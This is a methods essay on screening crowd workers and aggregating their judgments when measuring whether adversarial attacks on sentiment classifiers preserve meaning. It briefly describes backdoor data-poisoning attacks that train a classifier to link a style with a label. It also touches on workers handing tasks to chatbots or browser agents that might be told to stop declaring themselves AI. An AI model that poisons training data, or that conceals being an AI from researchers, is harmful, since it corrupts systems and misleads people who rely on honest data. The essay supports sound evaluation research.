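A typical attention check looks like an ordinary item but tells the worker which answer to select, so it avoids the question of whose reading is correct. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), which collected judgments of posts about well-being, placed three checks in each bundle of 30 posts and excluded the answers of anyone who failed two. This rule is lenient, since someone guessing between two answers on each check would pass half the time.

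How much work is rejected depends heavily on the type of check. In *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (Dunn, Pouget and colleagues, 2019), workers labeled computer-generated images of digits. The instructions told them to give particular answers to certain questions, and about 10% of the work failed this check. Almost none failed a second check, which used images with known labels.

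One explanation is that some people skipped the instructions but could still recognise a digit, in which case an instruction check would exclude workers whose labels were good. Another is that the instruction check had already caught most of the careless workers. We can't tell which is right from the published rates. A sentiment study could easily find out by checking how people who failed the instruction check labelled clear, unaltered reviews.

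*Real-World Summarization* (2025) reports that only 24% of crowd workers passed a check designed to be simple and visible, even though the researchers had screened participants, run several pilots and offered a bonus for passing. The researchers concluded that crowd workers are unsuitable for judging long texts when the judgment may be subjective. Short reviews require much less patience, so this failure rate probably doesn't apply to the sentiment studies.

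A minimum time for each question makes fast clicking less profitable. Dunn and colleagues enforced such a minimum, and they discarded a task's data if the worker had left more than 1% of the questions unanswered. But workers can still do something else during the wait and then guess.

Staged qualification spreads the screening over several tasks. Laverghetta and colleagues opened a short first task, with five control questions, to as many as 200 people. They then admitted up to 45, 36 and 27 workers to the next three stages. These numbers were limits set in advance, so they don't show how many workers failed.

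The acceptance rules at each stage were deliberately lenient. Workers who scored above 60% overall passed the first test, and those who scored between 40% and 60% passed if they got at least 75% of the attention checks right. The researchers then read the reasons workers had written for their answers, because some high scorers in a pilot had given nonsensical ones. They wanted to keep people who tried hard but scored badly, since a group of only high scorers would have varied less than people really do. A sentiment study has the same reason to keep attentive workers who interpret texts unusually, and asking workers which words decided their answers would help identify these people.

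### Do the checks predict good answers?

Recent evidence suggests that passing a check is fairly weak evidence that a worker's other answers are good. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), eight annotators took a qualification test for labelling German TikTok comments. One failed the attention checks with a single wrong answer out of three, because the pass mark was 80%. Another passed the checks, but on one of the two main questions their average kappa with the other annotators was only 0.13, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The researchers excluded both, but the attention checks alone would have kept the second.

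Low agreement may come from carelessness, a misunderstanding or a different but defensible reading, and kappa can't distinguish these. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that political knowledge, news consumption, education and total time spent on the survey did not reliably predict how well crowd workers agreed with human coders. It concludes that quality depends more on the text and the coding rule than on the person, though its sample of workers was modest and it could have missed small effects. If the same holds for altered reviews, stricter screening won't produce agreement on unclear texts.

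Extreme speed can be informative even if total time usually isn't. Su Lab found five workers who scored between 87% and 98% on the controls but gave the same answer to all 230 of their other items. They typically spent 6 to 14 seconds per item, where the lab expected at least 20. Their answers to the controls varied, so they evidently had some way of recognising the controls. Su Lab suspected that some were computer programs. Another possibility is that workers shared answers. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) cites earlier research showing that control questions are vulnerable to collusion.

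A sentiment study can also catch workers who give every text the same label by looking at their answers outside the control questions. If half the original texts in the sample are positive and half are negative, a worker who calls every text positive is easy to spot.

Passing a check has also become weaker evidence that a person read the text. In *Real-World Summarization*, two language models passed the attention check that 76% of the crowd workers failed. A worker who pastes everything into a chatbot may look unusually attentive. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* responded by forbidding AI use, blocking known browser agents and flagging participants who selected and copied the text. These measures make cheating less convenient, but a worker can still give a chatbot a photo of the screen.

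Researchers can instead judge workers by how often they agree with each other. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), which labelled Reddit posts as for Brexit, against it or neither, did this after a filter for high approval ratings failed to keep out careless workers. It removed workers who agreed with the majority on fewer than 25% of posts and had others redo their work. This threshold is very low, because random guessing among three labels should match the majority about a third of the time. The researchers later admitted only workers who had completed at least 20 annotations and agreed with the majority at least half the time.

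Agreement rose after the removals, but removing people who disagree always raises agreement somewhat. For altered reviews, a strict majority rule would replace the researchers' reading of doubtful texts with the most common one, and would still remove attentive people in the minority. A low threshold mostly avoids these problems. Statistical models of worker error use the same information but give unreliable workers less weight instead of removing them.

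*Play Favorites* (2025), a study of language models as judges, measured annotators' attention and accuracy separately. It removed annotators who repeatedly failed attention checks. To measure accuracy, a separate team with more training labelled 210 items, and the annotators' answers matched theirs 91% of the time on average. The study also reported how often the annotators agreed with one another. A sentiment study could likewise exclude workers only for failing attention checks, and report how often the remaining workers agree with experts on doubtful reviews.

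Few studies publish enough to tell whether their screening worked. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), which surveyed human evaluations of long computer-generated texts, found that only 6% of papers described any filtering of data, such as attention checks. Even reported removals can be hard to interpret. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) mentions removing more than 350 annotators who had failed several quality or performance checks, a count that includes both inattentive people and people whose work the researchers judged poor. Practitioners interviewed for *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) struggled to choose between known answers and agreement as a measure of quality, a choice the study calls a "universal challenge".

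## Restricting who may take part

Crowdsourcing platforms let researchers restrict a task to workers who live in certain countries, have a good record, or report certain language skills. In both of their studies, Xu and colleagues admitted only workers in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada. They gave no reason, but the reviews were in English, which most people in these countries speak fluently.

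### Country as a stand-in for fluent English

Country of residence is a rough guide to English skill. The filter admits residents who have only begun to learn English and bilingual residents who read another language better, but it excludes fluent speakers in Ireland, New Zealand, India and Nigeria. Amazon Mechanical Turk also excluded US citizens living abroad, according to its *FAQs*.

A country filter can also be used to get a culturally homogeneous sample. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed only people in the United States, and they note that many studies in their field do this for that reason. A shared culture could also help workers understand reviews, for example when a critic compares a film to an old comedy show.

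The filter works only if workers are where they claim to be. Mechanical Turk asked for a country of residence at sign-up, and US workers also had to provide taxpayer information and pass an identity check. But someone abroad may be able to use an account that another person opened. The worker can get past a website's check of internet addresses by connecting through a virtual private server, a rented computer in, say, an American data centre. The website then receives the server's address instead of the worker's.

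In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin ran the same survey on Mechanical Turk and on Prolific, a platform researchers use for surveys, and collected participants' internet addresses. On Mechanical Turk, 40.8% of participants shared closely related addresses, while on Prolific none did. This pattern could come from workers renting servers from the same company, one person with several accounts, or several people in one household. The figure suggests that many of the accounts did not belong to independent American readers, though it does not measure how many workers faked their location.

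### Measuring language skill directly

Dyrmishi and colleagues recorded how well their 378 participants knew English and compared the groups' answers about altered texts:

| English proficiency | Participants | Gave the reference label | Suspected alteration | Found added grammar errors | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited working | 59 | 72.4% | 54.8% | 31.7% | 2.26 |
| Professional | 183 | 72.6% | 64.6% | 40.1% | 2.00 |
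| Native or bilingual | 136 | 70.7% | 57.0% | 45.0% | 2.15 |

The researchers found no effect of proficiency on the sentiment labels. Each participant labelled five altered texts, so the limited-proficiency group gave about 295 answers and the native speakers about 680. The difference between the groups has a margin of error of about six percentage points. Native speakers might give the reference label up to four points more often, but a much larger advantage is unlikely.

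Equal rates don't quite prove that language skill is irrelevant, because two effects could cancel out. Someone with better English may recover the original opinion from a clumsy substitution, which raises the rate, but may also notice that a substitution has reversed the opinion, which lowers it. Unaltered texts would help to separate these effects, because better readers should give them the reference label more often. Dyrmishi and colleagues broke down only the answers on altered texts by proficiency, but they published their data, so others could do the same for the unaltered texts.

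Even the least proficient group had "limited working proficiency", which usually means enough English for routine tasks at work. Also, 178 participants came through channels such as LinkedIn and university networks instead of Prolific. If the non-native speakers came mostly from universities, they may have been unusually careful readers, which would hide a language effect.

Language skill matters more for some questions other than sentiment. Native speakers found added grammar errors in 45.0% of altered texts, while people with limited proficiency found them in only 31.7%, a difference too large to be due to chance. People with professional proficiency were the most likely to suspect alteration, so suspicion isn't simply a matter of better English. A study that asks only about sentiment could probably admit people with good English from any country. Xu and colleagues also asked how natural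 the texts were, which is a better reason to want native speakers.

Many platforms let researchers filter workers by how they describe their own English, but this gives limited assurance of their ability. In a pilot study in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people judged whether "they" referred to one person or several. Crowd workers who described themselves as English-language experts were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 80.8% for local students, though the pilot was too small for this difference to be statistically significant. A short reading test would measure workers' reading ability directly.

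### Approval rates and past tasks

Researchers also filter workers by approval rate, the share of a worker's submitted tasks that were approved. On Mechanical Turk, whoever posted a task had 30 days to approve and pay for the work or reject it. Returning a task unfinished did not affect a worker's rating. Dyrmishi and colleagues required a rate of at least 80% on Prolific, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) required 95% on the same platform, and Xu and Malkin required more than 98% on both platforms they used.

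A high approval rate means little unless the worker has completed a minimum number of tasks. Suppose a worker's long-run approval rate is 97%. After 100 tasks, this worker has a 19% chance of showing a rate of at least 99%. After 10,000 tasks, the chance is practically zero. Xu and Malkin therefore required at least 100 approved tasks on Mechanical Turk.

The larger problem is that researchers approve a lot of bad work. They usually can't prove that an answer about sentiment is wrong, and a rejection costs the worker money. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers about crowd workers who have language models write their answers. Of the 44 who had noticed such answers, only 39% had rejected submissions, and 30% had taken no action against the workers. Xu and Malkin paid everyone, including the people they suspected. Careless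 workers can therefore keep excellent approval rates. Mechanical Turk relied partly on the same rates when it gave its top workers the "Masters" qualification.

### A strict filter that failed

In *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries*, You, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023) set an unusually strict filter for crowd workers and still got useless answers. They studied backdoor attacks, which plant altered texts in a classifier's training data so that it learns to associate a certain style, such as biblical English, with one label. The researchers had to check whether people would read the intended sentiment in each text, which is very similar to the check needed for adversarial examples, although these texts are not adversarial examples in the sense used here.

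Workers on Mechanical Turk had to be adults in the United States with an approval rate of at least 99% and at least 10,000 approved tasks. They labelled the sentiment of SST-2 passages, some original and some rewritten by one of three attacks: SynBkd, which changes the sentence structure, and StyleBkd and LLMBkd, which imitate the style of the Bible or a tweet. Seven workers labelled each text, and the majority vote decided its label. Five graduate students at the local university, all native English speakers with no connection to the project, then did the same task with 600 texts.

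| Texts | Intended label, Mechanical Turk | Intended label, students |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 103 of 199 (52%) | 97 of 100 |
| SynBkd | 102 of 197 (52%) | 80 of 100 |
| StyleBkd, Bible | 98 of 200 (49%) | 78 of 100 |
| StyleBkd, tweets | 111 of 200 (56%) | 89 of 100 |
| LLMBkd, Bible | 122 of 200 (61%) | 98 of 100 |
| LLMBkd, tweets | 115 of 198 (58%) | 100 of 100 |

On unaltered texts, the majority vote of seven Mechanical Turk workers was right only 52% of the time, about as often as a coin toss. If each worker were right 80% of the time, independently of the others, the majority would be right about 97% of the time. Individual votes can therefore hardly have been better than chance.

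The workers weren't all picking at random, though. On 69 of the 199 unaltered texts, at least six of the seven workers agreed, whereas random answers would produce about 25 such texts. On 27 of these 69, they agreed on the wrong label. This could happen if many workers clicked the same answer every time, which would be right for the positive texts and wrong for the negative ones, or the reverse. The workers probably weren't using chatbots, because a language model would have labelled most of the unaltered texts correctly.

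Low pay doesn't explain the failure either. You and colleagues paid $0.03 per text and expected each to take less than five seconds, which comes to at least $21.60 an hour. The students received $25 for about an hour's work and labelled a text every six seconds. The researchers concluded that the students followed the instructions more carefully and took the task more seriously, and that their results were "more trustworthy".

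The filter was also less demanding than it looks, since 10,000 tasks take only about 14 hours at five seconds each. You et al. describe no quiz or control questions, which might have caught many of the workers who weren't reading.

Poor answers also hid most of the differences between the attacks. The students gave the intended label to 98 of LLMBkd's biblical texts and 80 of SynBkd's, a gap of 18 percentage points. The gap was 9 points on Mechanical Turk. The Mechanical Turk workers did just as badly on the unaltered texts, so their answers don't show that the attacks destroyed the sentiment.

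### Pay

Xu and colleagues paid $0.06 per assignment, which they estimated would take 30 seconds. This came to $7.25 an hour, the US minimum wage but less than the legal minimum in the other three countries from which they recruited. Workers who took longer than 30 seconds earned less per hour. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* paid $12 an hour, the rate Prolific recommended, and raised the payment if the task took longer than estimated. Dyrmishi and colleagues paid their Prolific participants an average of £9.89 an hour.

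Kauffman (2026) reports in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that pay on the platform was typically low. She depended on it for full-time work after an illness and rejects the argument that workers simply chose to accept its rates. Her account is a good reason to pay workers more, whether or not higher pay improves the data.

These studies offer little evidence that higher pay alone produces better answers. You and colleagues offered about three times as much per hour as Xu and colleagues in 2021, but got far worse labels for unaltered texts. The studies used different platforms and screening, so this doesn't show that pay has no effect. Xu and Malkin's survey is a fairer comparison between platforms, since it paid $1.25 for five minutes on both.

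### Answers from language models

Xu and Malkin surveyed people about their attitudes to drones, partly through open-ended questions. They recorded typing, pasting and switches between browser tabs, and flagged participants who appeared to have used a language model for at least one written answer. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk, although both groups had the same pay and the same country and approval filters. Each group had only about 50 people, and the researchers could not confirm individual cases, but the gap is too large to be explained by chance. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* mentions a 2023 study which estimated that up to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used AI.

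The problem may be more common than researchers realise. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 44 of the 100 researchers who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers had noticed some from language models. The share was 60% among those with more than five years of experience, so some of the less experienced researchers may have missed such answers.

These figures all concern written text, but a sentiment question needs only a click. Copying a 30-word review into a chatbot takes about as long as reading it, so workers have less reason to use one. With a browser agent, a program that reads web pages and clicks by itself, they don't need to copy anything. Xu and Malkin found no participants using such an agent, but they collected their data before these agents were widely available.

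Language model use is also harder to detect when workers click a label than when they write a paragraph. The researchers whom Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed most often noticed an AI-like writing style or unusually fast work, and a sentiment study can check only for speed. High baseline accuracy on the original texts can't rule out language models either, because these models usually label ordinary reviews correctly.

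A filter that keeps only the workers who agree most with experts could also favour those who hand the job to a chatbot. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, 165 workers in the United States labelled texts from published studies, and they agreed with trained human coders less than language models did.

If a language model supplies some of the answers, the effect on the measured preservation rate depends on how the model labels altered text. Suppose people find the sentiment preserved in 60% of an attack's texts and the model labels it preserved in 75%. If 30% of the answers come from the model, the measured rate is 64.5%. The problem would be worse for a study of whether language models can replace human judges, because the study would partly be comparing a model with itself.

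### Filters that still help

In Xu and Malkin's survey, the choice of platform made far more difference than the approval filter, which was the same on both platforms. The comparison with Mechanical Turk is now useful mostly for judging older studies, because the platform stopped accepting new customers on July 30, 2026, and Kauffman reports that Amazon has decided to close it on September 30. Prolific was already slightly more popular among the researchers whom Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed, with 53% having used it and 47% Mechanical Turk. However, Prolific's 8% rate dates from 2025 and may have risen since.

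Asking people not to use AI takes almost no effort. On Prolific, Xu and Malkin flagged four of 50 participants who had not been asked and none of 50 who had. The difference could be due to chance, and a request may work less well on people determined to cheat. Blocking copy and paste is more drastic, and on Mechanical Turk it led to lower-quality data.

Recording what workers do seems more useful than blocking it. Someone judging the sentiment of a short review has no obvious reason to copy it or to switch tabs after every text. Researchers can also occasionally ask a question that requires a typed answer, to get keystrokes to examine. Xu and Malkin recommend using instructions and questions aimed at AI to counter agents. The agents they tested often identified themselves as AI and refused surveys meant for people, though a worker might be able to instruct an agent to behave differently.

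Recruiting people locally avoids many of these problems, and it doesn't have to cost more. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, crowd workers cost $40.98 per 100 examples, but the researchers had to discard the work of 23 of the 41 workers. That raised the cost to $93.33 per 100 usable examples, compared with $68.75 for the local students. But a few students from one university are a narrow sample of readers, and they may agree on an ambiguous review that a wider public would read in several ways.

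## From several answers to a preservation rate

Suppose five workers rate an altered version of a negative review from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive), and they answer 1, 1, 3, 4 and 4. Whether the attack preserved the sentiment depends on how researchers combine these answers. Asthana and colleagues require a median below 3, so this text fails with a median of exactly 3. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* uses the mean, which is 2.6, so the text passes. A majority vote that treats 3 as "cannot tell" ends in a two-two tie. Xu and colleagues and Dyrmishi and colleagues report the share of all answers that match the reference label, rather than judging each text separately. Two of this text's five answers would count as matches.

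*Adversarial GLUE* (2021), a collection of altered texts for testing classifiers, has a stricter rule that at least four of five workers must give the original label. The table applies all five rules to three altered versions of a negative review.

| Ratings | Majority vote | Median | Mean | Four of five agree | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 3, 4, 4 | tie | not preserved | preserved | not preserved | 40% |
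| 2, 2, 2, 5, 5 | preserved | preserved | not preserved | not preserved | 60% |
| 1, 2, 2, 2, 4 | preserved | preserved | preserved | preserved | 80% |

In the second row, two extreme ratings outweigh three mild ones and raise the mean to 3.2. With fewer workers, a single extreme rating can do this. For example, ratings of 2, 2 and 5 average exactly 3.0. The study that used means dropped such texts, even though two of the three workers found the review negative.

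An odd number of workers prevents ties only if there are two possible answers. With "cannot tell" as a third option, five workers can split two, two and one. Researchers can count the sentiment of such a text as not preserved or ask another worker. Dropping the "cannot tell" answers is riskier, because a text with one "negative" and four "cannot tell" answers would then count as unanimously negative.

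The rule for combining workers' answers can change the preservation rate a lot. Suppose every text in a sample is somewhat unclear, so that each worker independently has a 70% chance of giving the original sentiment. On average, 70% of the answers then match the original sentiment. A majority of five workers gives the original sentiment for 84% of the texts, at least four do so for 53%, and all five for 17%. But if 70% of the texts clearly keep their original sentiment and the other 30% are clearly reversed, every rule gives 70%. The rules therefore differ only to the extent that workers disagree about individual texts.

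Another problem with requiring unanimity is that adding workers makes the standard stricter. *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024) proposes that every annotator must rate a Tibetan text's acceptability at 4 or 5 for it to pass. If each annotator has a 90% chance of approving a text, it passes 73% of the time with three annotators and 35% of the time with ten.

### Measuring agreement

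The simplest measure of agreement is how often two workers give the same answer, but people who click at random also agree fairly often. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement among answers to the same text, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if the same answers were shuffled among the texts. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

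*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which two observers label ten items 0 or 1 and disagree on four, so $D_o = 0.4$. Of their 20 answers, 14 are 0 and six are 1, and two answers drawn at random differ with probability $2 \cdot 14 \cdot 6 / (20 \cdot 19) = 0.44$. Alpha is therefore only 0.095, even though the observers agree on 60% of the items.

Alpha suits crowd work because it allows any number of workers and doesn't require everyone to read every text. It excludes texts with only one answer, since there is nothing to compare that answer with. On a five-point scale, the ordinal version of alpha treats the disagreement between a 4 and a 5 as smaller than that between a 1 and a 5.

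Alpha also depends on how common each answer is. Suppose half the original reviews are positive, an attack preserves the sentiment in 90% of them, and workers read each altered text correctly 90% of the time. If researchers compute alpha from the answers "positive" and "negative", they get 0.64. If they first recode each answer as "preserved" or "not preserved", they get 0.39 from the same data, because most answers are now "preserved", which raises chance agreement. A study that reports alpha should state which coding it used.

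*Adversarial GLUE* reports Fleiss' kappa, a close relative of alpha. For altered SST-2 passages, kappa averaged 0.26 before filtering. It was 0.50 for TextBugger, which makes typos, and 0.20 for TextFooler, presumably because a typo leaves readers in less doubt than a strange synonym. After fairly strict filtering, the average was 0.52. If the two labels were about equally common, a kappa of 0.52 means that workers were unanimous on only about 40% of the remaining texts and that one worker disagreed on each of the others.

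High agreement doesn't guarantee correct answers either. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, point out that two people who make the same mistake count as agreeing, and that difficult items can lead many people to the same mistake. Alpha also gives one figure for the whole group, so it can't show which workers were careless.

### Estimating each worker's error rates

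If most workers are reasonably good, their answers can show who the bad ones are. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a method for this using patient records, where nobody knew the true answers. In their model, each text has one true label, and each worker has a fixed probability of giving each answer for each true label. The probability that text $i$ has true label $\ell$ is then

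$$P(T_i = \ell \mid \text{answers}) \propto \rho_\ell \prod_j \pi^{(j)}_{\ell,\, y_{ij}},$$

where $\rho_\ell$ is the share of texts with label $\ell$, $y_{ij}$ is worker $j$'s answer for text $i$, and $\pi^{(j)}_{\ell,k}$ is the probability that worker $j$ answers $k$ when the truth is $\ell$. The product covers everyone who read the text.

The labels and error rates are both unknown, so a program estimates them in turn. It can begin with each text's majority label and calculate how often each worker departs from it. It then recalculates the label probabilities, giving more weight to reliable workers, and updates the error rates from those probabilities. *Identify ambiguous tasks combining crowdsourced labels by weighting Areas Under the Margin* (2022) repeats these steps until the likelihood, a measure of how well the model fits the answers, changes by less than one in a million.

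An example from Passonneau and Carpenter, recast here in terms of sentiment, shows how the model can overturn a majority. Suppose 20% of texts are positive and 80% negative. Two workers call a text positive, but they also call 40% and 30% of negative texts positive. A third worker, who is right about 90% of positive texts and 80% of negative ones, calls it negative. The first two are right about positive texts 75% and 65% of the time, so the two possibilities have these weights:

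$$\text{positive: } 0.2 \cdot 0.75 \cdot 0.65 \cdot 0.1 = 0.00975$$

$$\text{negative: } 0.8 \cdot 0.4 \cdot 0.3 \cdot 0.8 = 0.0768$$

The probability that the text is positive is 0.00975 divided by the sum, or 11%. If positive and negative texts were equally common, it would be 34%, so the better worker's answer would still be more likely to be correct.

The model also works when a worker clicks "positive" every time, because that answer is equally likely whatever the true label and so cancels out. Passonneau and Carpenter therefore kept the answers of the few workers they had blocked for poor performance.

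Their data came from a different task, choosing the dictionary sense of a word in a sentence, with 20 to 25 answers for most sentences. A sentiment study with 50 texts and five answers each has far less data. With three possible answers, the full model has six free error rates per worker. If 25 workers read ten texts each, the program must estimate 150 error rates from 250 answers. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) warns that the full model often overfits small datasets, and describes a simpler version with a single accuracy per worker. The simpler version is safer for most sentiment studies.

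### Careless answers and ambiguous texts

The Dawid–Skene model assumes that, once the true label is fixed, workers make mistakes independently. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this a simplification that has nevertheless proved very useful. The assumption is reasonable for mistakes caused by careless clicking, but poor when a garbled review misleads several workers at once.

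The model does even worse on a text with no clear sentiment. Suppose five workers are each right 90% of the time on clear texts, and they split three to two over "surprisingly sappy motorbike". If both labels are equally common, the model gives the majority's label a probability of 90%. It assumes that every text has a true label, so it treats the two minority answers as careless mistakes. Adding "unclear" as a possible true label helps, but the data must then include enough unclear texts to estimate how workers answer them.

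How often workers split can show whether carelessness alone explains their disagreement. If each worker is right 90% of the time and errors are independent, five workers should split three to two on about 8% of clear texts, or four out of 50. If 15 of the 50 texts split that way, many of them are probably ambiguous. Ambiguity is also the more likely cause when the workers who disagree do well on unaltered reviews, since careless workers would make mistakes on those too.

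Giving more weight to the workers who do best overall can reduce accuracy when a job mixes different kinds of text. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) describes a case with two types of item, where the Dawid–Skene method relied mostly on workers who were experts in only one type and mislabelled the other. Majority voting did better. A sentiment study could have this problem if it combined typo attacks with word substitutions, since someone who reads through typos easily may be no better at interpreting odd synonyms.

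For an ambiguous text, the split in workers' answers is a useful result. If 60% of careful readers find a review negative and 40% find it positive, neither label describes it well. Publishing every answer, with an anonymous code for each worker, would let others combine the answers using whichever rule they prefer.

### How precise the rate is

Suppose the researchers have settled on a rule and found the sentiment preserved in 40 of 50 texts. The rate for this sample is 80%, but another 50 texts from the same attack would give a somewhat different figure. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the attack's true rate:

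$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z \sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p (1 - \hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed rate, $n$ is the number of texts, and $z = 1.96$ for a 95% interval. For 40 out of 50 texts, the interval runs from 67% to 89%. For 160 out of 200, it is narrower, from 74% to 85%. Unlike the simpler "plus or minus two standard errors", the formula also works when the observed rate is at or near 0% or 100%. If all 50 texts were preserved, the simpler interval would have zero width, while the Wilson interval would start at 93%.

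Comparing two attacks is harder because both rates are uncertain. With 50 texts per attack, a study has an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference only if the true rates differ by about 25 percentage points or more, such as 80% and 55%. To have the same chance of detecting a difference between 80% and 70%, it needs about 290 texts per attack, and for 80% and 75% it needs about 1,100. Fewer texts may be enough if both attacks alter the same reviews, because differences between the reviews then affect both rates alike.

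Asking more workers about the same 50 texts helps much less than adding texts. If $p$ is the expected share of matching answers, $n$ the number of texts and $m$ the number of workers per text, the standard error of the observed share is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\left(\alpha + \frac{1-\alpha}{m}\right)}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is Krippendorff's alpha for answers coded as "preserved" or "not preserved". Extra workers shrink only the term that is divided by $m$. The other term reflects the luck of which texts were drawn, and only more texts can reduce it. With $p = 0.7$ and $\alpha = 0.4$, the standard errors are:

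| Texts | Workers per text | Answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 6.5 points |
| 50 | 5 | 250 | 4.7 points |
| 50 | 25 | 1,250 | 4.2 points |
| 250 | 1 | 250 | 2.9 points |
| 250 | 5 | 1,250 | 2.1 points |

Five answers on each of 50 texts give an error of 4.7 points. A common mistake is to treat them as 250 independent observations, which understates the error as 2.9 points. Adding workers, however many, can't bring the error for 50 texts below 4.1 points.

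Researchers can avoid this mistake with a bootstrap. They draw 50 texts at random from their 50, allowing repeats and keeping each text's answers together, and recalculate the rate. They repeat this a few thousand times and use the spread of the rates to estimate the uncertainty.

Collecting one answer per text is the most efficient way to estimate a rate, but it can't show whether workers agree or which individual texts are valid. If those questions matter, using three or five workers per text is a sensible compromise.

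### Correcting for worker error

Testing more texts doesn't remove the error caused by workers' mistakes. If an attack preserved the sentiment of every text but workers were right only 90% of the time, the measured preservation rate would be about 90%.

Suppose workers choose between "positive" and "negative" and are right with probability $a$ on any text. Let $p$ be the true preservation rate. A text whose sentiment is preserved gets a matching answer with probability $a$. A reversed text gets one only when the worker makes a mistake, with probability $1-a$. The observed rate is therefore

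$$r = a\,p + (1-a)(1-p),$$

and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{r + a - 1}{2a - 1}.$$

For unaltered texts $p = 1$, so the original-text baseline is an estimate of $a$. With the figures from Dyrmishi and colleagues, 88.78% for original texts and 71.86% for altered ones, the corrected rate is

$$p = \frac{0.7186 + 0.8878 - 1}{2 \cdot 0.8878 - 1} = \frac{0.6064}{0.7756} \approx 78\%.$$

Dividing 71.86% by 88.78% gives 81%, which is too high because it doesn't account for the reversed texts that workers mistakenly labelled with the original sentiment.

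The correction also magnifies sampling error. Dyrmishi and colleagues collected 1,656 answers on altered texts and about 1,900 on originals, so their corrected rate is still fairly precise, with a range of roughly 75% to 81% if the answers are independent. With 50 answers of each kind, the margin of error would be about 17 points either way.

If workers have to guess at unclear texts, the formula counts about half of those texts as preserved. If 20% of the texts in this example were unclear, the corrected rate of 78% would include 10 percentage points from unclear texts, and only 68% of the texts would actually be preserved. A "cannot tell" option would separate the unclear texts from the preserved ones, but the correction would then require an estimate of how workers answer unclear texts, which can't be obtained from clear originals.

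The most doubtful assumption is that workers are as accurate on altered texts as on originals. In the same study, participants rated the clarity of altered texts at 2.60 on a four-point scale, compared with 3.44 for originals. The underlying reviews may also be harder to judge, if attacks succeed more easily on mixed ones. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found a similar effect in unaltered texts. When researchers keep only the examples that are difficult for a model, people agree less on the examples selected with stronger models.

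Lower accuracy on altered texts would mean a higher corrected rate, because more of the mismatches would be mistakes:

| Workers' accuracy on altered texts | Corrected preservation rate |
|---|---|
| 88.8% | 78% |
| 85% | 81% |
| 80% | 86% |
| 75% | 94% |
| 71.9% | 100% |

The last row is hard to accept as a description of a successful attack, because it would mean that every text kept its sentiment but more than a quarter of the answers were wrong. If the attack made the texts so confusing that attentive people misread them, those answers shouldn't count as worker error, because sentiment preservation is defined by what people read. The correction should remove only mistakes caused by inattention. Accuracy on the original texts gives a reasonable estimate of how common those mistakes are, unless workers try less hard when a text is garbled.

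Researchers could check this by asking a few people to read a random sample of the altered texts slowly, without seeing the originals, and comparing their answers with the crowd's. If the careful readers give the original sentiment much more often, the crowd was less attentive on altered texts and 78% is too low. If they are as divided as the crowd, the attack caused the confusion, and raising the rate would hide the damage.

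## What the studies found, and why they disagree

Published preservation rates for attacks on sentiment classifiers range from 31% to 93%. Part of the spread comes from the attacks, since some choose their replacement words more carefully than others. But the rates for TextFooler alone range from 41% to 93%, so how researchers run their studies must also matter.

| Study | Sentiment texts | Who judged them | Rule | Original texts | Altered texts |
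|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzantot and colleagues | 100 IMDb reviews | 20 volunteers | Share of answers | Not reported | 92.3% |
| Meng and Wattenhofer | 100 IMDb reviews | Five Mechanical Turk workers per text | Majority | 92% | 90% |
| Mozes and colleagues (2021) | 170 IMDb reviews | Three or four Prolific workers per text | Mean | No percentage | 58% to 93% |
| Asthana and colleagues | IMDb, SST-2 and tweets | Five Mechanical Turk workers per text | Median | Not reported | 31% to 80% |
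| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Short IMDb, Rotten Tomatoes and Yelp reviews | 378 participants | Share of answers | 88.8% | 55% to 88% |

Where the last column gives a range, it covers the different attacks in the study.

### Two attacks that seem to do little damage

Alzantot and colleagues' attack imitates natural selection. It creates 60 altered versions of a review, favours those that come closest to fooling the classifier, mixes pairs of them and changes more words. Replacements come from counter-fitted embeddings, and a language model filters out words that fit the context badly. The attack fooled an LSTM, an older kind of neural network, on 97% of reviews and changed 14.7% of the words on average.

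The 92.3% is a share of the volunteers' answers, although the paper's abstract describes it as a share of the altered texts. Without ratings of the originals, we can't tell how much of the remaining 7.7% the attack caused. It may have caused none, because people in other studies gave unaltered reviews the "wrong" label in 8% to 14% of cases.

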